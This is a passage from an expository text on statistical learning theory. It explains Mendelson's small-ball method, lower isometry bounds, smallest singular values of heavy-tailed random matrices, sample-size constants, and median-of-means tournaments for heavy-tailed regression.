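The textbook remedy is a net, a finite set of functions such that every member of the class lies close to one of them. Suppose the class consists of the linear functions $\langle t,x\rangle$ with $|t|=1$, and $s$ is the point of the net nearest to $t$, at distance at most $\varepsilon$. On the sample, the root mean square of $\langle t,X_i\rangle$ is at least that of $\langle s,X_i\rangle$ minus $\varepsilon$ times the largest root mean square over all directions. The argument therefore needs an upper bound on this largest root mean square, which heavy tails rule out. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant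 Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) compares the two arguments and points out that the small-ball method does not need such a bound.

What the method uses instead is the Rademacher average. Let $H$ be a set of functions of norm 1 that satisfy the small-ball condition with constants $\kappa$ and $\theta$. In this notation, Mendelson's theorem says that if

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varepsilon_ih(X_i)\right|\ \le\ \frac{\kappa\theta}{32},$$

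then with probability at least $1-2e^{-\theta^2N/2}$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies $|h(X_i)|\ge\kappa/2$ on at least $\theta N/4$ of the sample points. The points may differ from one function to the next. The proof is short.

**The ramp.** The natural thing to study is the fraction of hits, which is the sample average of an indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 at $\kappa$. A jump has infinite slope, which would rule out the contraction step below. So replace the indicator by

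$$\varphi(s)=\begin{cases}0,& s<\kappa/2,\\ 2s/\kappa-1,&\kappa/2\le s\le\kappa,\\ 1,& s>\kappa.\end{cases}$$

This ramp lies below the indicator of $s\ge\kappa/2$ and above the indicator of $s\ge\kappa$. The fraction of points with $|h(X_i)|\ge\kappa/2$ is therefore at least the sample average of $\varphi(|h|)$, while the true mean of $\varphi(|h|)$ is at least $\theta$. Write

$$D=\sup_{h\in H}\left(\mathbb{E}\varphi(|h(X)|)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varphi(|h(X_i)|)\right).$$

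Then the fraction is at least $\theta-D$ for every $h$ simultaneously, so it is enough to show that $D\le3\theta/4$. The conclusion holds at level $\kappa/2$, rather than the assumed level $\kappa$, because the ramp rises between these two levels.

**Bounded differences.** Since $\varphi$ takes values between 0 and 1, replacing one sample point changes $D$ by at most $1/N$. By the bounded differences inequality, $D$ therefore exceeds its mean by more than $s$ with probability at most $e^{-2Ns^2}$. Taking $s=\theta/2$ gives $D\le\mathbb{E}D+\theta/2$ with probability at least $1-e^{-\theta^2N/2}$.

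**Symmetrisation and contraction.** Inserting random signs, as in the classical argument, bounds $\mathbb{E}D$ by twice the Rademacher average of the functions $\varphi(|h|)$. The ramp vanishes at 0 and has slope at most $2/\kappa$, so the contraction theorem removes it at the cost of a factor $2\cdot2/\kappa$. Altogether

$$\mathbb{E}D\ \le\ \frac8\kappa\;\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varepsilon_ih(X_i)\right|\ \le\ \frac8\kappa\cdot\frac{\kappa\theta}{32}=\frac\theta4 .$$

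Hence $D\le\theta/4+\theta/2=3\theta/4$, so for every $h$ in $H$, $|h|$ is at least $\kappa/2$ on at least a fraction $\theta/4$ of the sample points. At those points $h^2$ is at least $\kappa^2/4$, so the sample average of $h^2$ is at least $(\theta/4)(\kappa^2/4)=\kappa^2\theta/16$.

### What is left of concentration

Mendelson acknowledged that the title *Learning without Concentration* slightly overstates what the proof does. He meant that learning is possible even when concentration fails, not that the proof avoids concentration inequalities. The proof uses the bounded differences inequality, but applies it to averages of numbers between 0 and 1, which concentrate on both sides whatever the distribution of the data. A value of $\kappa$ and a value of a million each add 1 to the sum of the ramps, so the tail of $h$ cannot affect this step.

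Contraction survives in the same way, because it now applies to a ramp of slope at most $2/\kappa$ and not to the squared loss.

Heavy tails can still cause problems through the Rademacher average, where the values $h(X_i)$ appear without truncation. The theorem requires only the expected supremum, though, and for all linear functions of uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, the second moments bound this by $\sqrt{d/N}$. Heavy tails can have a larger effect for other classes. In sparse regression, where the class limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, the supremum depends on the largest few coordinates of $\frac1N\sum\varepsilon_iX_i$, and heavy tails can make these much larger than a Gaussian calculation suggests. This is also why Zhao's construction does not contradict the theorem. For large $N$, the Rademacher average over its small set of directions must exceed the threshold.

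### From one radius to all larger ones

So far the functions all have norm 1. Learning requires a bound for every $f$ in the class beyond some distance $r$ from $f^*$, and convexity supplies it. Put $H=F-f^*$. If $h=f-f^*$ is in $H$ and $0\le\lambda\le1$, then

$$\lambda h=\big(\lambda f+(1-\lambda)f^*\big)-f^*,$$

and the function in brackets belongs to $F$ because $F$ is convex. So $H$ contains the whole segment from 0 to each of its members. Mathematicians call such a set star-shaped around 0.

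Suppose $f$ is at distance $\rho\ge r$ from $f^*$, and let $h=f-f^*$. Multiplying $h$ by $r/\rho$ gives a member of $H$ with norm $r$. If the theorem holds for the functions in $H$ of norm $r$, each divided by $r$, then $|(r/\rho)h|\ge\kappa r/2$ on at least $\theta N/4$ sample points. Multiplying both sides by $\rho/r$ gives $|h|\ge\kappa\rho/2$ at the same points.

Every function at a large radius has a scaled copy at each smaller radius, but a function near $f^*$ may have no counterpart further out. Mendelson described this as the normalised layers of a star-shaped class becoming richer towards zero. Among the layers at radius $r$ or more, the one at $r$ is therefore the hardest, and checking it is enough for all the others.

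It remains to find the smallest radius at which the theorem applies. With $R(r)$ for the localised Rademacher average, as before, define the version-space radius

$$r_Q=\inf\left\{r>0:\ R(r)\le\frac{\kappa\theta}{32}\,r\right\}.$$

For any $r>r_Q$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-\theta^2N/2}$, every $f$ in $F$ with $\|f-f^*\|\ge r$ satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(f-f^*)(X_i)^2\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa^2\theta}{16}\,\|f-f^*\|^2 .$$

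This property is called a lower isometry. The version space is the set of functions in $F$ that agree with $f^*$ at every sample point, and the inequality shows that they are all at distance less than $r$ from $f^*$. The inequality does not involve the target $Y$. Without noise, ERM picks a member of the version space, so its error is at most $r_Q$. When there is noise, the final error theorem also includes a second radius.

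The definition of $r_Q$ compares $R(r)$ with $r$, while the classical fixed point $k^*$ compares it with $r^2$, so the new condition is much weaker at small radii. In the linear class, $R(r)\le r\sqrt{d/N}$, so the factor $r$ cancels and the inequality holds at every radius once $N$ is a large enough multiple of $d$. Then $r_Q=0$, and the bound correctly gives zero error for noiseless regression, whereas the classical theorem gave an error of order $d/N$.

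The proof uses only differences between $f^*$ and other members of the class. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) notes that this is also true of its own bounds, but keeps the stronger assumption by convention.

### The smallest singular value

The same argument first appeared in random matrix theory. Place the sample points in a matrix $\Gamma$ with rows $X_i/\sqrt N$. Its smallest and largest singular values are the minimum and maximum, over vectors $t$ of length 1, of

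$$|\Gamma t|=\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\langle t,X_i\rangle^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

If the coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the true root mean square is 1 in every direction, so the gap between the singular values and 1 measures how much the sample distorts lengths. If the smallest singular value is 0, some nonzero linear function equals zero at every sample point.

Researchers used to bound the largest and smallest singular values of a random matrix together. The benchmark was the Bai–Yin theorem, which covers matrices with independent entries of mean 0, variance 1 and finite fourth moment. As $N$ and $d$ grow with $d/N$ tending to $\beta$, the singular values fill the range from $1-\sqrt\beta$ to $1+\sqrt\beta$. Without a finite fourth moment, the largest singular value is unbounded. In *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*, Koltchinskii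 and Mendelson (2013) suspected that treating the two bounds together was misleading. An upper bound on the largest singular value requires some control of the length of $X$, but they expected the smallest to stay away from zero under almost no assumptions.

Their theorem confirms this. Suppose $\mathbb{E}\langle t,X\rangle^2=|t|^2$ for every $t$, and the $L_2$ norm of every linear function is at most $L$ times its $L_1$ norm. Then there are positive constants $c_1,c_2,c_3$, depending only on $L$, such that for $N\ge c_1d$ the smallest singular value is at least $c_3$ with probability at least $1-2e^{-c_2N}$. The coordinates need not be independent. Independent Student coordinates with 3 degrees of freedom satisfy the hypothesis, so this lower bound applies to them, even though their infinite fourth moment leaves the largest singular value without an upper bound.

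*Matrix anti-concentration inequalities with applications* (2021) credits this work with also introducing the small-ball condition, for singular values. Mendelson applied the condition to learning a year after this work. The matrix's rows can also be features computed by a neural network.

The constant $c_3$ may be well below 1. With slightly stronger assumptions Koltchinskii and Mendelson obtained a sharper result by counting at many levels. For any function,

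$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(X_i)^2=2\int_0^\infty u\cdot\frac{\#\{i:|h(X_i)|>u\}}{N}\,du ,$$

so cutting the integral off at a high level $A$ can only lower it. Below $A$ they compared each empirical fraction with its true probability, uniformly over all linear functions. If the tail probabilities fall at least as fast as $u^{-(2+\eta)}$, the part above $A$ carries little of the norm. For $\eta>2$ they recovered a bound of Bai–Yin type, $1-c\sqrt{d/N}$. For tails of order $u^{-3}$ the shortfall from 1 is of order $(d/N)^{1/3}$, up to a logarithm; an earlier theorem of Srivastava and Vershynin had given $(d/N)^{1/4}$, and only for the expected value.

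### Tropp's recipe for signal recovery

Signal recovery is the problem of finding a vector $x_0$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ from $N$ linear measurements. Often $N$ is far below $d$, and recovery is then possible only if $x_0$ has some structure, such as few non-zero entries. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the measurement vectors, and let $y=\Phi x_0+e$, where the error $e$ has length at most $\eta$. A standard method minimises a convex measure of complexity over all $x$ with $|\Phi x-y|\le\eta$. For sparse vectors, this measure is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

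Let $u=\hat x-x_0$ be the error of the solution $\hat x$. Since $x_0$ meets the constraint, $\hat x$ is no more complex than $x_0$, so $u$ lies in the cone of directions along which the complexity does not increase. Both $\hat x$ and $x_0$ fit the data to within $\eta$, so $|\Phi u|\le2\eta$. If $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $|\Phi v|$ over unit vectors $v$ in the cone, then $|u|\le2\eta/\lambda$. The argument again requires only a lower bound on $|\Phi v|$, this time over unit vectors in the cone.

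Tropp distilled the method into three steps:

1. Bound $\lambda$ from below by the theorem for a whole class, in terms of the small-ball probability and the average size of the cone under random signs.
2. Bound the small-ball probability from below with the Paley–Zygmund inequality.
3. Bound the average size from above by the techniques developed for Gaussian widths.

In his version of the first step, for all $t>0$,

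$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac\kappa2\,\theta\sqrt N-2W-\frac\kappa2\,t$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-t^2/2}$. Here $\theta$ is the least probability, over unit vectors $v$ in the cone, that a measurement of $v$ has absolute value at least $\kappa$, and $W$ is the expected supremum of $\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum\varepsilon_i\langle X_i,v\rangle$ over the same vectors. The first term grows like $\sqrt N$, while $W$ often stays near the Gaussian width of the cone. For a vector with $s$ non-zero entries, that width squared is at most $2s\log(d/s)+2s$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $s=50$ this is about 630, so the required number of measurements is a multiple of 630 and not of 10,000.

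The recipe proved useful where measurements have heavier tails than a Gaussian. In phase retrieval, one observes only the squared magnitudes $\langle\psi_i,x_0\rangle^2$, which are linear measurements of the matrix $x_0x_0^{\mathsf T}$, and recovers that matrix. Even when the $\psi_i$ are Gaussian, these measurements contain products of Gaussians, which have heavier tails. Tropp showed that a constant multiple of $d$ measurements suffices, which is the right order. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Heavy-Tailed Quadratic Sampling* extends this to $d\times d$ matrices of rank $r$, with order $rd$ measurements, when the entries of the measurement vectors are independent and have slightly more than four finite moments. *Stable Phase Retrieval* (2025) describes the small-ball method as a standard way to prove such lower bounds.

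Random signs do badly here, although they are ideal for linear functions of a single coordinate. If every entry of $\psi$ is $\pm1$, the squares of the first and second entries are equal, so no number of measurements can distinguish the matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the first diagonal position from the matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the second. The small-ball probability of their difference is zero. Tropp also pointed out that the method assumes independent, identically distributed measurements, which excludes some practical schemes such as random filtering.

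### How large are the constants?

Return to linear functions of $d$ uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The Rademacher average at norm 1 is at most $\sqrt{d/N}$, so the theorem applies as soon as

$$\sqrt{\frac dN}\le\frac{\kappa\theta}{32},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N\ge\left(\frac{32}{\kappa\theta}\right)^2d .$$

With $\kappa=1/2$ and $\theta=0.1875$, this requires a sample of about $116{,}500\,d$. For Gaussian inputs the true probability is $\theta=0.617$, and the requirement drops to about $10{,}800\,d$. A regression of house prices on ten measurements would need over a million sales in the first case and about 108,000 in the second.

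These numbers can far exceed the amount of data that least squares requires. For Gaussian inputs, Tropp quotes a sharper theorem, which relies on special properties of Gaussian variables and puts the smallest singular value of $\Gamma$ at roughly $1-\sqrt{d/N}$ or higher when $d$ is large. At $N=10{,}800\,d$, the sample average of squares is then about 98% of the true mean in the worst direction, while the small-ball theorem guarantees just under 1%. The sample average reaches 1% of the true mean in that direction at about $N=1.23\,d$.

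Most of the excess comes from the proof. The factor 32 is the product of 2 for the ramp, 2 for symmetrisation, 2 for contraction and 4 because the Rademacher term can be at most a quarter of $\theta$. It becomes 1,024 when squared. Choosing a better $\kappa$ helps little, since for Gaussian inputs the best value is near 0.75 and still requires about $8{,}900\,d$ samples. Tropp's version avoids the factor 2 for contraction by taking the supremum without absolute values, and it allows the Rademacher term to be nearly as large as $\theta$. Its lower bound becomes positive at about $1{,}820\,d$ samples for $\theta=0.1875$ and $168\,d$ for $\theta=0.617$, but just above those thresholds the bound is close to zero and holds with little confidence. Mendelson's theorem requires more samples, but with $\kappa=1/2$ its failure probability at the threshold is at most $2e^{-2048d}$.

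The required sample size must grow at least in proportion to $d$, because with fewer than $d$ points some non-zero linear function vanishes on the whole sample. The dependence on the distribution is a more serious problem than the factor 1,024. If one knows only that $\|h\|\le A\|h\|_1$, the constants from the previous section give $\kappa\theta=1/(8A^3)$, and the required sample size grows like $A^6$. For independent Student coordinates with 3 degrees of freedom, where $A=\pi/\sqrt2$, it is about 7.9 million times $d$. Tropp's bound for measurements with light tails contains a sixth power of a similar ratio, and he claimed accuracy only up to that dependence. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Heavy-Tailed Quadratic Sampling* likewise leaves open whether its moment-dependent constants are optimal.

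Some loss in the lower bound is inherent in the small-ball assumption. Mendelson called it "unfortunate but unavoidable" that the guaranteed fraction of the norm is not close to 1. For example, suppose $|h|$ equals $\kappa$ with probability $\theta$, is otherwise almost always 0, and very rarely takes a value large enough to bring the norm up to 1. If that value is rare enough, a sample of size $N$ will probably miss it. This function satisfies the small-ball condition, but its average square on a typical large sample is close to $\kappa^2\theta$. The theorem guarantees $\kappa^2\theta/16$, so no proof from the same assumption could improve the fraction by more than a factor of 16.

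## What error rate follows, and how sharp is it?

The lower isometry keeps only a small fraction of each squared distance, but that is enough to fix the rate at which ERM learns. Put $c=\kappa^2\theta/16$ and $h=f-f^*$. Except with probability at most $2e^{-\theta^2N/2}$, every $f$ in the class that lies further than $r_Q$ from $f^*$ has an average excess loss on the sample of at least

$$c\|h\|^2+\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,h(X_i).$$

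Since ERM selects only functions whose average excess loss is zero or negative, it can make a large error only if the noise term is at most $-c\|h\|^2$. The noise term grows in proportion to the distance $\|h\|$ and the quadratic term grows with its square, so the quadratic term should be larger in magnitude at large enough distances.

### The noise radius

The noise term has a mean as well as a random part. In a convex class, as noted at the outset, $\mathbb{E}\,\xi h(X)\ge0$, and so

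$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,h(X_i)\ \ge\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,h(X_i)-\mathbb{E}\,\xi h(X).$$

This is the line of the proof that needs convexity, to control the sign of the noise term's mean. In a non-convex class, that mean can be negative and large enough to outweigh the small fraction of $\|h\|^2$ that the lower isometry guarantees.

To control the random part, take the supremum

$$M(s)=\sup_{h\in F-f^*,\ \|h\|\le s}\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\varepsilon_i\,h(X_i)\Big| ,$$

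which measures how well functions within distance $s$ of $f^*$ can match the noise on the sample. The noise radius $r_M(\gamma,\delta)$ is the smallest $s$, or more exactly the infimum of all $s>0$, for which $M(s)\le\gamma s^2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The classical fixed point $k^*$ uses the random signs alone. Here each sign multiplies the actual noise $\xi_i$, so halving the noise halves the supremum. In the bounded setting, contraction shows that $r_M$ is at most of the order of $k^*$. Mendelson defined $r_M$ through a probability, and not through a mean as for $r_Q$, because the mean of a heavy-tailed supremum can be far from its typical value.

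Giné and Zinn proved a symmetrisation inequality for probabilities that loses a factor of 4 in the size of the deviation and another factor of 4 in the probability. Hence, at $s=r_M(\gamma,\delta/4)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the noise average of every $h$ of norm $s$ lies within $4\gamma s^2$ of its mean. If $h$ has a larger norm $\rho$, we scale it by $s/\rho$, as in the proof of the lower isometry. The scaled function has norm $s$, so the deviation for $h$ itself is at most $(\rho/s)\cdot4\gamma s^2=4\gamma s\rho\le4\gamma\rho^2$. When $\|h\|$ exceeds both radii, the average excess loss is therefore at least $(c-8\gamma)\|h\|^2$, which is positive if $\gamma<c/8$.

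That completes the proof of the main theorem of *Learning without Concentration*. Let $F$ be a closed, convex class that satisfies the small-ball condition with constants $\kappa$ and $\theta$, and let $\gamma<\kappa^2\theta/128$. Then for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta-2e^{-\theta^2N/2}$,

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|\ \le\ 2\max\{r_M(\gamma,\delta/4),\ r_Q\}.$$

Mendelson's statement has 64 instead of 128 because the printed proof drops the factor 2 in front of the noise term. Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, quote a version in which the squared radius also bounds the excess risk.

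The theorem puts no condition on $Y$ beyond a finite second moment, and the noise may depend on $X$. When there is little noise, mistakes come from functions that are indistinguishable from $f^*$ on the sample, and $r_Q$ determines the error. As the noise grows, $r_M$ determines the error instead.

### Linear regression

For linear functions of $d$ uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, $r_Q$ is zero once $N\ge(32/\kappa\theta)^2d$, and the noise needs only a short calculation. Let $V=\frac1N\sum\xi_iX_i$. The noise term is at least $-2|V|\|h\|$, so the function that ERM selects must satisfy $c\|h\|^2\le2|V|\|h\|$, that is, $\|h\|\le2|V|/c$. Because $f^*$ minimises the risk over a whole linear space, $\xi X$ has mean zero. If $\xi$ is independent of $X$ and has variance $\sigma^2$, it follows that

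$$\mathbb{E}|V|^2=\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\,\xi^2|X|^2=\frac{\sigma^2d}{N}.$$

By Markov's inequality $|V|^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2d/(\delta N)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Otherwise, and if the lower isometry holds,

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\ \le\ \left(\frac{32}{\kappa^2\theta}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2d}{\delta N}.$$

Lecué and Mendelson (2014), in *Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, proved this with 16 in place of 32, for samples of at least $160{,}000\,d/\theta^2$. The rate $\sigma^2d/N$ is the best possible for Gaussian noise, and the theorem achieves it even if the noise has no finite moment beyond the second. But the constant is large. For Gaussian inputs with $\kappa=1/2$ and $\theta=0.617$, even the bound with 16 is about 10,800 times $\sigma^2d/(\delta N)$.

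The previous benchmark, a theorem of Audibert and Catoni, assumed that the largest value of every linear function is at most $\sqrt B$ times its $L_2$ norm. This $B$ must be at least $d$, because $|X|^2$ has mean $d$ and so some input $x$ has $|x|^2\ge d$. The linear function with coefficient vector $x$ takes the value $|x|^2$ at that input, but its norm is only $|x|$. Lecué and Mendelson showed that the older theorem therefore gives a rate of $d^3/N$ at best, and needs a sample of order $d^4$ to do so. With ten measurements per house, the bound is a hundred times too large and requires a sample of about 10,000, ignoring constants.

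The proof used independence only for the mean of $\xi^2|X|^2$, so it is enough that the variance of $\xi$ given $X$ never exceeds $\sigma^2$. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* makes this assumption. The rate $d/N$ also holds if $\xi$ has a fourth moment and $\|h\|_4\le B\|h\|$ for every linear $h$, because the mean is then at most $B^2d\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\xi^4}$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This second condition covers the case where prices curve upwards with floor area and a straight line leaves the curvature in $\xi$.

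Bounded features cannot replace the small-ball condition here. Lecué and Mendelson set $Y=1$ and used as features the indicators of $d$ disjoint events so rare that the sample probably misses at least one. The data don't determine the coefficient of a missed indicator, so ERM may return any value for it, and the excess risk of ERM has no upper limit.

### An example with bounded data

Mendelson compared the two theories on a sparse regression problem known as the persistence problem, using bounded data so that the classical theorem applies. Let the coordinates of $X$ be $d=1{,}000$ independent random signs. The class contains the linear functions whose coefficients' absolute values sum to at most $R=10$. The target is $Y=\langle t_0,X\rangle+W$, where $t_0$ meets the same constraint and $W$ is $\pm0.1$ with equal probability. The sample size is $N=10{,}000$.

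Two constraints limit the differences at distance at most $s$ from $f^*$. Their length is at most $s$, which alone gives a Rademacher average of at most $s\sqrt{d/N}$. The sum of their absolute coefficients is at most $2R$, which gives about $R/\sqrt N$ times the square root of a logarithm. The smaller of the two applies, and they cross near $s=R/\sqrt d\approx0.32$. Closer to $f^*$ than that, the constraint on the coefficients has no effect and the class looks like all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. For the noise radius, multiply both by $\sigma$. Solving for the fixed points, and setting every unspecified constant to 1, gives

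$$r_Q^2=\begin{cases}\dfrac{R^2}{N}\log\dfrac{2d}{N},&N\le d,\\[2mm]0,&N>d,\end{cases}\qquad
r_M^2=\begin{cases}\dfrac{R\sigma}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\log\dfrac{2d\sigma}{R\sqrt N}},&N\le d^2\sigma^2/R^2,\\[2mm]\dfrac{\sigma^2d}{N},&N>d^2\sigma^2/R^2.\end{cases}$$

In the example $r_Q=0$ and $r_M^2=0.01\times1{,}000/10{,}000=0.001$. The classical bound on the squared error is

$$\frac{R^2}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\log\frac{2d}{\sqrt N}}=\sqrt{\log20}\approx1.73 .$$

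This is the formula for $r_M^2$ with $\sigma$ replaced by $R$. The classical theorem requires functions with values in $[-1,1]$, so one must first divide them all by about $R$. The resulting bound is the same as if the rescaled noise had size 1. Undoing the division turns that into noise of size $R$, a hundred times the true value. Other sample sizes and noise levels give the following squared errors.

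| $N$ | $\sigma$ | Classical bound | $r_Q^2$ | $r_M^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | 9.48 | 0.277 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.235 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |

Suppose that all the coefficients of $t_0$ equal 0.01. The squared length of $t_0$ is then 0.1, so always predicting zero gives a squared error of 0.1. The classical bound does not guarantee that ERM does even this well. The true constants are not 1 and differ between the two theorems, so the actual ratio may not be 1,700. But the classical bound stays at 1.73 as the noise vanishes, and changing its constant would not make it shrink with the noise.

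### Lower bounds

Suppose two functions $f$ and $g$ in the class agree at every sample point but are a distance $D$ apart. If the noise is the same in both cases, the targets $f(X)+W$ and $g(X)+W$ produce identical data. A learning procedure must return one function, which by the triangle inequality is at least $D/2$ away from $f$ or from $g$. The size of the version space therefore limits how accurate any procedure, including ERM, can reliably be.

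*Learning subgaussian classes* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2013) proves that for every procedure there is a function $f$ in the class such that, when the target is $f(X)+W$, the error is at least a quarter of the diameter of the version space with probability at least 1/2. *`local' vs. `global' parameters* (2015) uses the same fact to derive lower bounds for whole classes of targets. Since $r_Q$ bounds the version space from above, it is the right measure of error at low noise whenever that bound is tight. Mendelson thought the bound was rarely loose, and it is tight for the sparse class above. The error of 0.277 in the first row of the table is therefore unavoidable up to a constant, even without noise.

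The noise radius is harder to match. The best results are for subgaussian problems, where the $p$-th moment norm of every difference is at most a constant times $\sqrt p$ times its $L_2$ norm, and the noise has similarly light tails. The supremum in the definition of $r_M$ then behaves like $\sigma$ times that of a Gaussian process $G_h$, a family of jointly normal variables with the same variances and covariances as the functions $h(X)$. The noise radius becomes

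$$s^*=\inf\left\{s>0:\ \sigma\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F,\ \|f-f^*\|\le s}G_{f-f^*}\le\gamma s^2\sqrt N\right\}.$$

Lecué and Mendelson showed that ERM attains the larger of $s^*$ and a Gaussian version of $r_Q$, with a failure probability that is exponentially small in $N(s^*)^2/\sigma^2$ when the noise dominates. If the Gaussian process is regular enough, no procedure can do better when the noise is Gaussian.

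The regularity assumption is needed because the lower bound is based on counting functions. If the ball of radius $r$ around $f^*$ contains more than about $\exp(Nr^2/\sigma^2)$ functions whose mutual distances are comparable to $r$, then $N$ noisy observations are not enough to identify the right one. The Gaussian supremum also depends on the structure of the class at much finer scales, so it can be larger than this count suggests. There may be a gap between the two in general, but they agree for the full linear class and for the sparse class, and the bound $\max\{r_Q^2,r_M^2\}$ in the example is optimal up to constants.

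### The price of confidence

So far the confidence level has been fixed. With heavy-tailed noise, ERM does much worse when higher confidence is required. The linear regression bound on the squared error is proportional to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, so lowering $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the bound 10,000 times larger. For Gaussian noise and inputs, the corresponding bound is of order $\sigma^2\max\{d,\log(1/\delta)\}/N$. With $d=100$, the same change in $\delta$ leaves this bound unchanged, because $\log(1/\delta)$ rises only from about 5 to 14 and so stays below $d$.

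The weak probability bound that Markov's inequality gives for least squares cannot be improved in general beyond constant factors. Lecué and Mendelson considered standard Gaussian inputs and noise that is usually 0 but equals $\pm\sqrt{xN}$ with probability $1/(xN)$, so its variance is 1. For $N=10{,}000$ and $x=100$, the noise is $\pm1{,}000$ once in a million draws. About one sample in a hundred contains such a value, and in that sample the average of $\xi_i^2$ is at least 100. Given the noise values, the squared error of least squares is of order $d/N$ times this average. So with probability of order $1/x$, the error is at least a constant times $xd/N$, which matches the upper bound.

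Assuming that higher moments of the noise are finite helps only partly. Lugosi and Mendelson note that if we know only that the $q$-th moment is finite, we cannot hope to control the noise term at its usual size with a failure probability below the order of $N^{1-q/2}$. For $q=4$ this is $1/N$, which is still far from exponentially small.

How much confidence can any method have? Lugosi and Mendelson give a limit. A procedure that achieves accuracy $r$ for every noise-free target in the class, and for every target with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, must fail with probability at least

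$$\exp\big(-c_0N\min\{1,r^2/\sigma^2\}\big)$$

for at least one of these targets, where $c_0$ is an absolute constant. At the accuracy $r^2=\sigma^2d/N$ this is $e^{-c_0d}$. ERM reaches that level in subgaussian problems but not with heavy tails.

### Median-of-means tournaments

The remedy starts from an estimator of a single mean, which divides $N$ independent copies of a variable $Z$ into $n$ blocks of $m$ points, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average is further than $2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Z)/m}$ from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that far off only if at least half the block averages are, and since the blocks are independent, this has probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. The failure probability is therefore exponentially small in $n$, even though $Z$ needs only a finite variance. A single enormous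 observation affects only one block average, so it barely changes the median. As in the small-ball argument, the proof counts how many terms satisfy a bound and ignores the size of the rest.

Lugosi and Mendelson compared functions in pairs, in a procedure they called a median-of-means tournament. They did this instead of selecting the function with the smallest median-of-means estimate of its loss because medians are not linear, which makes these estimates hard to control over a whole class. The tournament divides the data into three equal parts and takes the desired accuracy $r$ as an input.

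The tournament estimates the distance between each pair of functions $f$ and $g$ by averaging $|f(X_i)-g(X_i)|$ over small blocks of inputs from one part of the data and taking the median of these averages. If the median is below a threshold proportional to $r$, the functions are too close for a useful comparison and their match is a draw. Otherwise, the match is decided on fresh data, also split into blocks. The function with the smaller average loss on a block wins that block, and a function that wins more than half the blocks wins the match. The tournament keeps every function that has not lost a match. With high probability, $f^*$ wins every match that is not a draw, so it survives, and any other survivor must have drawn with $f^*$ and is therefore within a constant times $r$ of it.

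If the noise is independent of $X$, every survivor has small enough excess risk. In general, a function near $f^*$ can still have too large an excess risk, because the mean of $\xi h(X)$ may be much larger than $\|h\|^2$. A final round tests for this on the remaining data by computing block averages of $(g-f)(X)\,(f(X)-Y)$ for survivors $f$ and $g$. The mean of this product is half the rate at which the risk changes as one moves from $f$ towards $g$, so a strongly negative value means that $g$ improves on $f$. The tournament returns a survivor $f$ for which no other survivor $g$ gives a strongly negative average on half the blocks or more.

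The confidence is optimal because of the block length. On a block of $m$ points, the noise term fluctuates by about $\sigma\|h\|/\sqrt m$, while the quadratic term is of order $\|h\|^2$, so at distance $r$, $f^*$ should win a typical block once $m$ is a large enough multiple of $\sigma^2/r^2$. When the noise dominates, the number of blocks is therefore of order $Nr^2/\sigma^2$, and the failure probability is exponentially small in that number, as in the lower limit. For linear regression at the optimal accuracy, the number of blocks is of order $d$, and the squared error is at most a constant times $\sigma^2d/N$ with probability $1-2e^{-c_1d}$ for some constant $c_1>0$.

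For general targets, the theorem assumes a convex class and bounded ratios of the $L_4$ to the $L_2$ norm for differences of functions in the class and for $f(X)-Y$. With independent noise, a bounded ratio of the $L_p$ to the $L_2$ norm on the span of the class, for some $p>2$, is enough, and the noise needs only finite variance. The tournament needs the norm ratio and an upper bound on the noise level as inputs, and it compares every pair of functions in a class that is usually infinite. It shows what accuracy is possible but is hardly a practical replacement for least squares.

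The accuracy still depended on Rademacher averages, which heavy-tailed inputs can inflate. Bartl and Mendelson removed this dependence with a different procedure, which assumes that the learner knows the $L_2$ distances between functions up to a constant factor. The procedure's error depends on Gaussian versions of $r_Q$ and $r_M$ even when the data are heavy-tailed, and it estimates the noise level from the data. Two problems with the same covariances and noise level therefore have the same upper bound, whatever their tails. Bartl and Mendelson called this result "totally unexpected", since there had been no sign that the limiting Gaussian process governed the error at a finite sample size.

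### Penalised estimators

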